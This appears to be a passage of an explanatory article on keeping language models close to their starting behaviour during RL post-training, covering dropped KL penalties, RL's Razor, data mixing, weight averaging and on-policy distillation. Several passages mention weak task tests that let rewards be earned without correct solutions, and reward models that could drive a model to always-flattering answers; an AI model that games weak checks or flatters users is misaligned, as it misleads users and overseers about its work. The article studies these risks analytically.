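Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open project from February 2025, used simple rule-based rewards and no KL penalty, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*. The paper on Dr. GRPO, a modified version of GRPO, argued that rule-based rewards remove the concern about scoring unfamiliar answers, and that training without a reference model saves memory and computation. Mistral's report on its reasoning model Magistral dropped the penalty for a reason similar to DAPO's: the policy diverged substantially even with one, so keeping a copy of the reference model wasn't worth the resources. That is a good argument against a light penalty, but it doesn't show that the divergence was harmless.

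Checkable rewards can also be wrong. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated 14,601 tasks for agents that work in a computer terminal, each with a program to test the result. A language model that reviewed the tasks judged 76.4% of the tests too weak to enforce a correct solution, and found that another 10.9% of tasks gave away the answer. The team repaired most of the faulty tasks and discarded the rest. This improved the reward itself, which a KL penalty can't do. Training on the repaired set raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite to 65.6%, compared with 59.8% for training on the original set.

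### Current practice

Preference training with a learned reward model still normally includes the penalty, as in Lambert's textbook chapter. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert says that the open training library open-instruct uses a fixed β of 0.05 and that recipes for training agents are dropping the penalty.

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight Chinese model, removes the KL term from the reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". Rewards in that stage depend only on whether the answer is right or wrong. A later stage trains the model on qualities such as empathy and writing style, partly with learned reward models. The report's description of that stage doesn't mention a KL penalty, so it is unclear whether anything kept the policy close to a reference model when the learned rewards could be inaccurate.

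Lambert writes that the recipes for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. *Kimi K2* (2025) combines checkable rewards with the model's own judgements of its outputs, so developers have omitted the penalty even where a program can't check everything. The policy may still have a short-term anchor, though. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* gives the Kimi loss as the average of

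[(1/η) log(π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − r(x, y) + b]²,

where π_t is the latest policy, η sets the step size and b is a baseline. With the right baseline, the loss is zero when π is proportional to π_t · exp(ηr). This is one round with a moving reference and a penalty weight of 1/η. It ties each update to the latest policy, but not to the starting model.

Ivison and colleagues set the KL coefficient β to zero. Lambert, a co-author, explains that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), another recipe for terminal agents, also trains with no KL term.

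These recipes often constrain a different kind of drift, between the policy that generates an answer and the policy being trained. The two can differ because agents may take dozens of turns on a task, and one set of machines generates their answers while another updates the weights. Ivison and colleagues use a method that ignores a token in the update if its probability under the two policies differs by more than about 0.1. GLM-5 ignores tokens whose probabilities in the generating and training software differ by more than a factor of two. Both rules compare the policy with a very recent version of itself, so, like PPO's limit on each update, they don't cap the total change.

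Training runs have also become longer. Lambert (2026) estimates in a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. For Beam, an open model from October 2026, it took more than 1.7 times as many. A policy with no anchor has far more opportunity to move away from its starting point in a run of that size.

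OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the penalty weights or reference models used to train their current systems, so outsiders don't know whether the most widely used assistants were trained with a KL penalty towards their starting models.

### Stability without the penalty

Removing the penalty can make training unstable. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training easily collapsed without it, and that a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent collapse. The k3 estimator might explain why such a small weight had an effect, as it might for NVIDIA's long run.

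*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar failure in GRPO on tasks that give a reward only at the end. Without a KL penalty, the error rate rose during training, and adding the penalty prevented this. The networks started from scratch and had no earlier behaviour to preserve, so the penalty measured distance from the policy that had just generated the answers. A KL penalty can therefore stabilise training without retaining anything from a starting model.

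Other methods can also stabilise training. Ivison and colleagues often saw runs collapse after 300 steps. They reduced the problem by calculating the model's final layer more precisely, sampling more answers per task and fixing faults in the computers that ran the tasks. One such fix let training continue smoothly to 1,000 steps instead of collapsing at 300. Their unpenalised 9-billion-parameter model also improved outside its training tasks. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from 46.2% to 55.3%. This is evidence that dropping the penalty need not damage related skills, but it is little evidence about honesty or variety in conversation.

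### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that reinforcement learning naturally tends to stay close to the starting model. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or using software tools. Some learned from example answers through supervised fine-tuning, and others through GRPO with no KL penalty and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They measured forgetting on unrelated benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and tests of general knowledge, coding and instruction-following.

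At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning forgot much less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning left scores on the old benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them as it improved the new skill. The difference was largest in mathematics. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

#### Why on-policy training stays close

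Suppose a network earns full reward for naming any even number. At first it answers 2 60% of the time, 4 20% of the time and an odd number 20% of the time. If training removes the odd answers and keeps the ratio of 2 to 4 the same, the policy ends at 75% for 2 and 25% for 4. Its KL from the starting model is ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, the smallest possible for a policy that is always right. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all answer 4 also produces a policy that earns full reward, but its KL is 1.61 nats.

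Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training, which includes GRPO, converges to the correct policy with the smallest KL under certain conditions. Rewards must be 0 or 1, and if the model can represent two policies, it must also be able to represent any mixture of them. Real networks don't generally meet the second condition.

An experiment on the science questions tested which part of reinforcement learning reduces forgetting. Training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO, which also learns from incorrect ones. Two methods that used answers from elsewhere moved further from the starting model and forgot more, even though one of them also learned from incorrect answers. Evidently, training on the policy's own fresh answers was the decisive factor. The experiment is good evidence against another research group's explanation, which credited the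 incorrect answers.

Supervised fine-tuning forgets more even though it minimises a forward KL, which favours covering everything in the target distribution. That target is the distribution of training examples, so the loss rewards the policy for covering those examples but not for keeping the starting model's other behaviour.

#### KL as a predictor of forgetting

The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot on old tasks. The best predictor was the forward KL, which is averaged over the starting model's answers. In a toy experiment with a small image-recognition network, a curve based on the forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, more than the other measures did.

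| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting explained (toy task) |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 96% |
| Reverse KL | 93% |
| Change in weights, three measures | 34% to 58% |
| Change in internal activity, two measures | 52% to 55% |

For language models, the forward KL explained 71%. Lambert's lecture quotes only the 96% figure, which makes the relationship look stronger than it is for these models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

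In the toy task, it was also possible to calculate which correct labels were closest to the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This strongly supports the idea that closeness to the starting model matters more than the training method, at least for this small network.

#### Limits of the finding

The theory covers rewards that are either 0 or 1. With such rewards, many policies can be perfect, and training can lead to the one closest to the starting model. A reward model gives graded scores, so there may be only one best answer and therefore only one perfect policy. If only flattering answers earn full reward, even the closest perfect policy will always produce flattering answers.

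Training also doesn't always find the nearest policy. In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment, that policy would have kept both of the equally rewarded numbers, but training lost one. Losing one adds so little KL that a developer relying on KL to detect forgetting could easily miss it.

Staying close to the starting model may be harder over several stages of training. GLM-5's developers trained it on fresh answers in its reasoning stage, yet they warn that optimising for one objective after another can cause a "cumulative degradation of previously acquired capabilities". Shenfeld and colleagues trained on only one new task at a time. They say they don't know why a larger KL on a new task damages old skills, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models. Their results justify tracking KL during training, but are weak evidence that a long run without a penalty will preserve a particular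 trait.

### Mixing in earlier data

A developer can also keep training the model on the kind of text it should still handle well. InstructGPT, an OpenAI assistant from 2022, did this with pretraining data. As Lambert's lecture sets out, its objective added

γ · E[log π(x)],

averaged over pretraining texts x, where γ sets the weight of this term. Each update then raised the reward and also improved the model's predictions of ordinary text. The aim was to repair losses on public language benchmarks.

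OpenAI also tested whether a heavier KL penalty could restore scores on two reading-comprehension tests. Even at β = 2, a hundred times the usual value, the scores didn't fully recover, and the reward fell substantially. Mixing in pretraining data restored the scores with little loss of reward. The experiment is old, but it compares the two methods directly.

*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 blog post from Thinking Machines Lab, describes training Qwen3-8B on internal company documents. Before this training, the model scored 85% on IF-eval, a test of following instructions. Training on documents alone cut the score to 45%. When 30% of the data consisted of chat answers written by the original model, the score fell only to 79%, but the model learned less about the company, scoring 36% instead of 43% on questions about the documents.

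No mixture kept the full 85%, and even training on chat data alone lowered the score. In a separate test, a larger Qwen model got worse at following instructions when it trained on its own answers, even though such data should on average leave the model unchanged. The researchers suggest that each small batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution and so shifts the model slightly. The stored answers then no longer match what the changed model would write, and the errors build up.

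### Averaging weights with the starting model

WARP, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024, pulls the model back after training.

1. Train several policies separately, each with a KL penalty towards a moving average of its own weights.
2. Merge the trained policies' weights into one model.
3. Move the merged weights part of the way back towards the starting model.
4. Use the result as the starting point for the next round.

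Moving the weights partway back towards their starting values can reduce KL proportionally more than it reduces the gain in reward, because KL grows with the square of a small change. Going halfway back keeps about half the gain but only a quarter of the KL. In DeepMind's experiments with Gemma models, averaging the trained weights with the starting weights gave a higher reward at a given KL than stopping ordinary training earlier.

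The calculation assumes that the model's behaviour changes smoothly between the two sets of weights, which is less likely the further apart the weights are. Averaging also couldn't repair Wolf and colleagues' badly over-optimised runs. It reduces every change, so it weakens new skills along with new faults.

### On-policy distillation from an earlier model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the on-policy version, the student writes the answers and the teacher only evaluates them. If the teacher is an earlier version of the student, this can restore behaviour that later training has damaged.

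1. Choose prompts that call for the lost behaviour.
2. Let the current model answer them.
3. For each token, subtract the current model's log-probability from the earlier model's.
4. Use the difference as the token's reward and update the current model.

Training makes tokens more common if the earlier model, which acts as the teacher, gives them higher probability than the current model does, and makes other tokens rarer. The average reward is the negative reverse KL, so this is the usual KL penalty used for a different purpose. Thinking Machines Lab notes that code with a KL penalty needs only a one-line change to make the teacher the reference model. No other reward competes with the KL term, so optimising it exactly would return the model to the teacher's behaviour on the training prompts. How much the model changes on other prompts depends on how far the training generalises.

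The researchers applied this to the model trained on the 70–30 mixture of documents and chat, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher and a set of general chat prompts. The trained model's IF-eval score rose from 79% to 83%, close to the original model's 85%. Its score on company questions also rose from 36% to 41%, so it hadn't lost the new knowledge. The researchers propose alternating between learning new material and recovering old behaviour.

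The damage here came from training on documents, not from preference training, and recovery was shown for only one skill on one benchmark. Flattery or a loss of variety might be harder to reverse. *GLM-5* gives some reason for optimism, since its last training stage uses the same method to recover skills after several stages of reinforcement learning. The final models from earlier stages act as teachers, each on prompts from its own training.

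This kind of distillation has spread quickly. In a typical 2026 recipe, developers train separate specialists and then distil them into one model. Lambert's December lecture lists DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those trained this way. Developers who dropped the KL penalty from reinforcement learning may therefore still minimise a reverse KL later, but towards teachers that have already been through reinforcement learning. The distilled model can preserve the starting model's traits only if those teachers still have them.

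*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the student and teacher need compatible ways of thinking, and that the teacher must offer abilities beyond what the student saw in training. An earlier version of the student, used as the teacher, easily meets the first condition but seems to fail the second. Its success in the Qwen experiment suggests that recovering a lost skill is easier than learning a new one. Outputs may still become less varied, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) found for a related method in which a model learns from itself with the help of sampled demonstrations.

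### What each method holds fixed

| Method | What it keeps close to the earlier model | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty during training | Probabilities of the policy's answers | Training prompts |
| Mixing in earlier data | Ability to predict selected texts | The selected texts |
| Averaging weights | The weights themselves | Every prompt, indirectly |
| On-policy distillation | Probabilities of the policy's next tokens | Prompts chosen for the purpose |

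Averaging weights is the only one of these methods that doesn't require a choice of prompts or texts, which helps if a developer doesn't know what might go wrong. But in Shenfeld and colleagues' toy task, changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less accurately than changes in the answers. Weight changes of the same size can have very different effects on behaviour.

Data mixing and distillation can more easily target a particular trait. To protect frankness, for example, a developer could distil from an earlier model on prompts that invite flattery, much as Azarbal and colleagues computed a KL penalty on chosen conversations. The main risk, as in their experiment, is that the protection may not extend to other topics.
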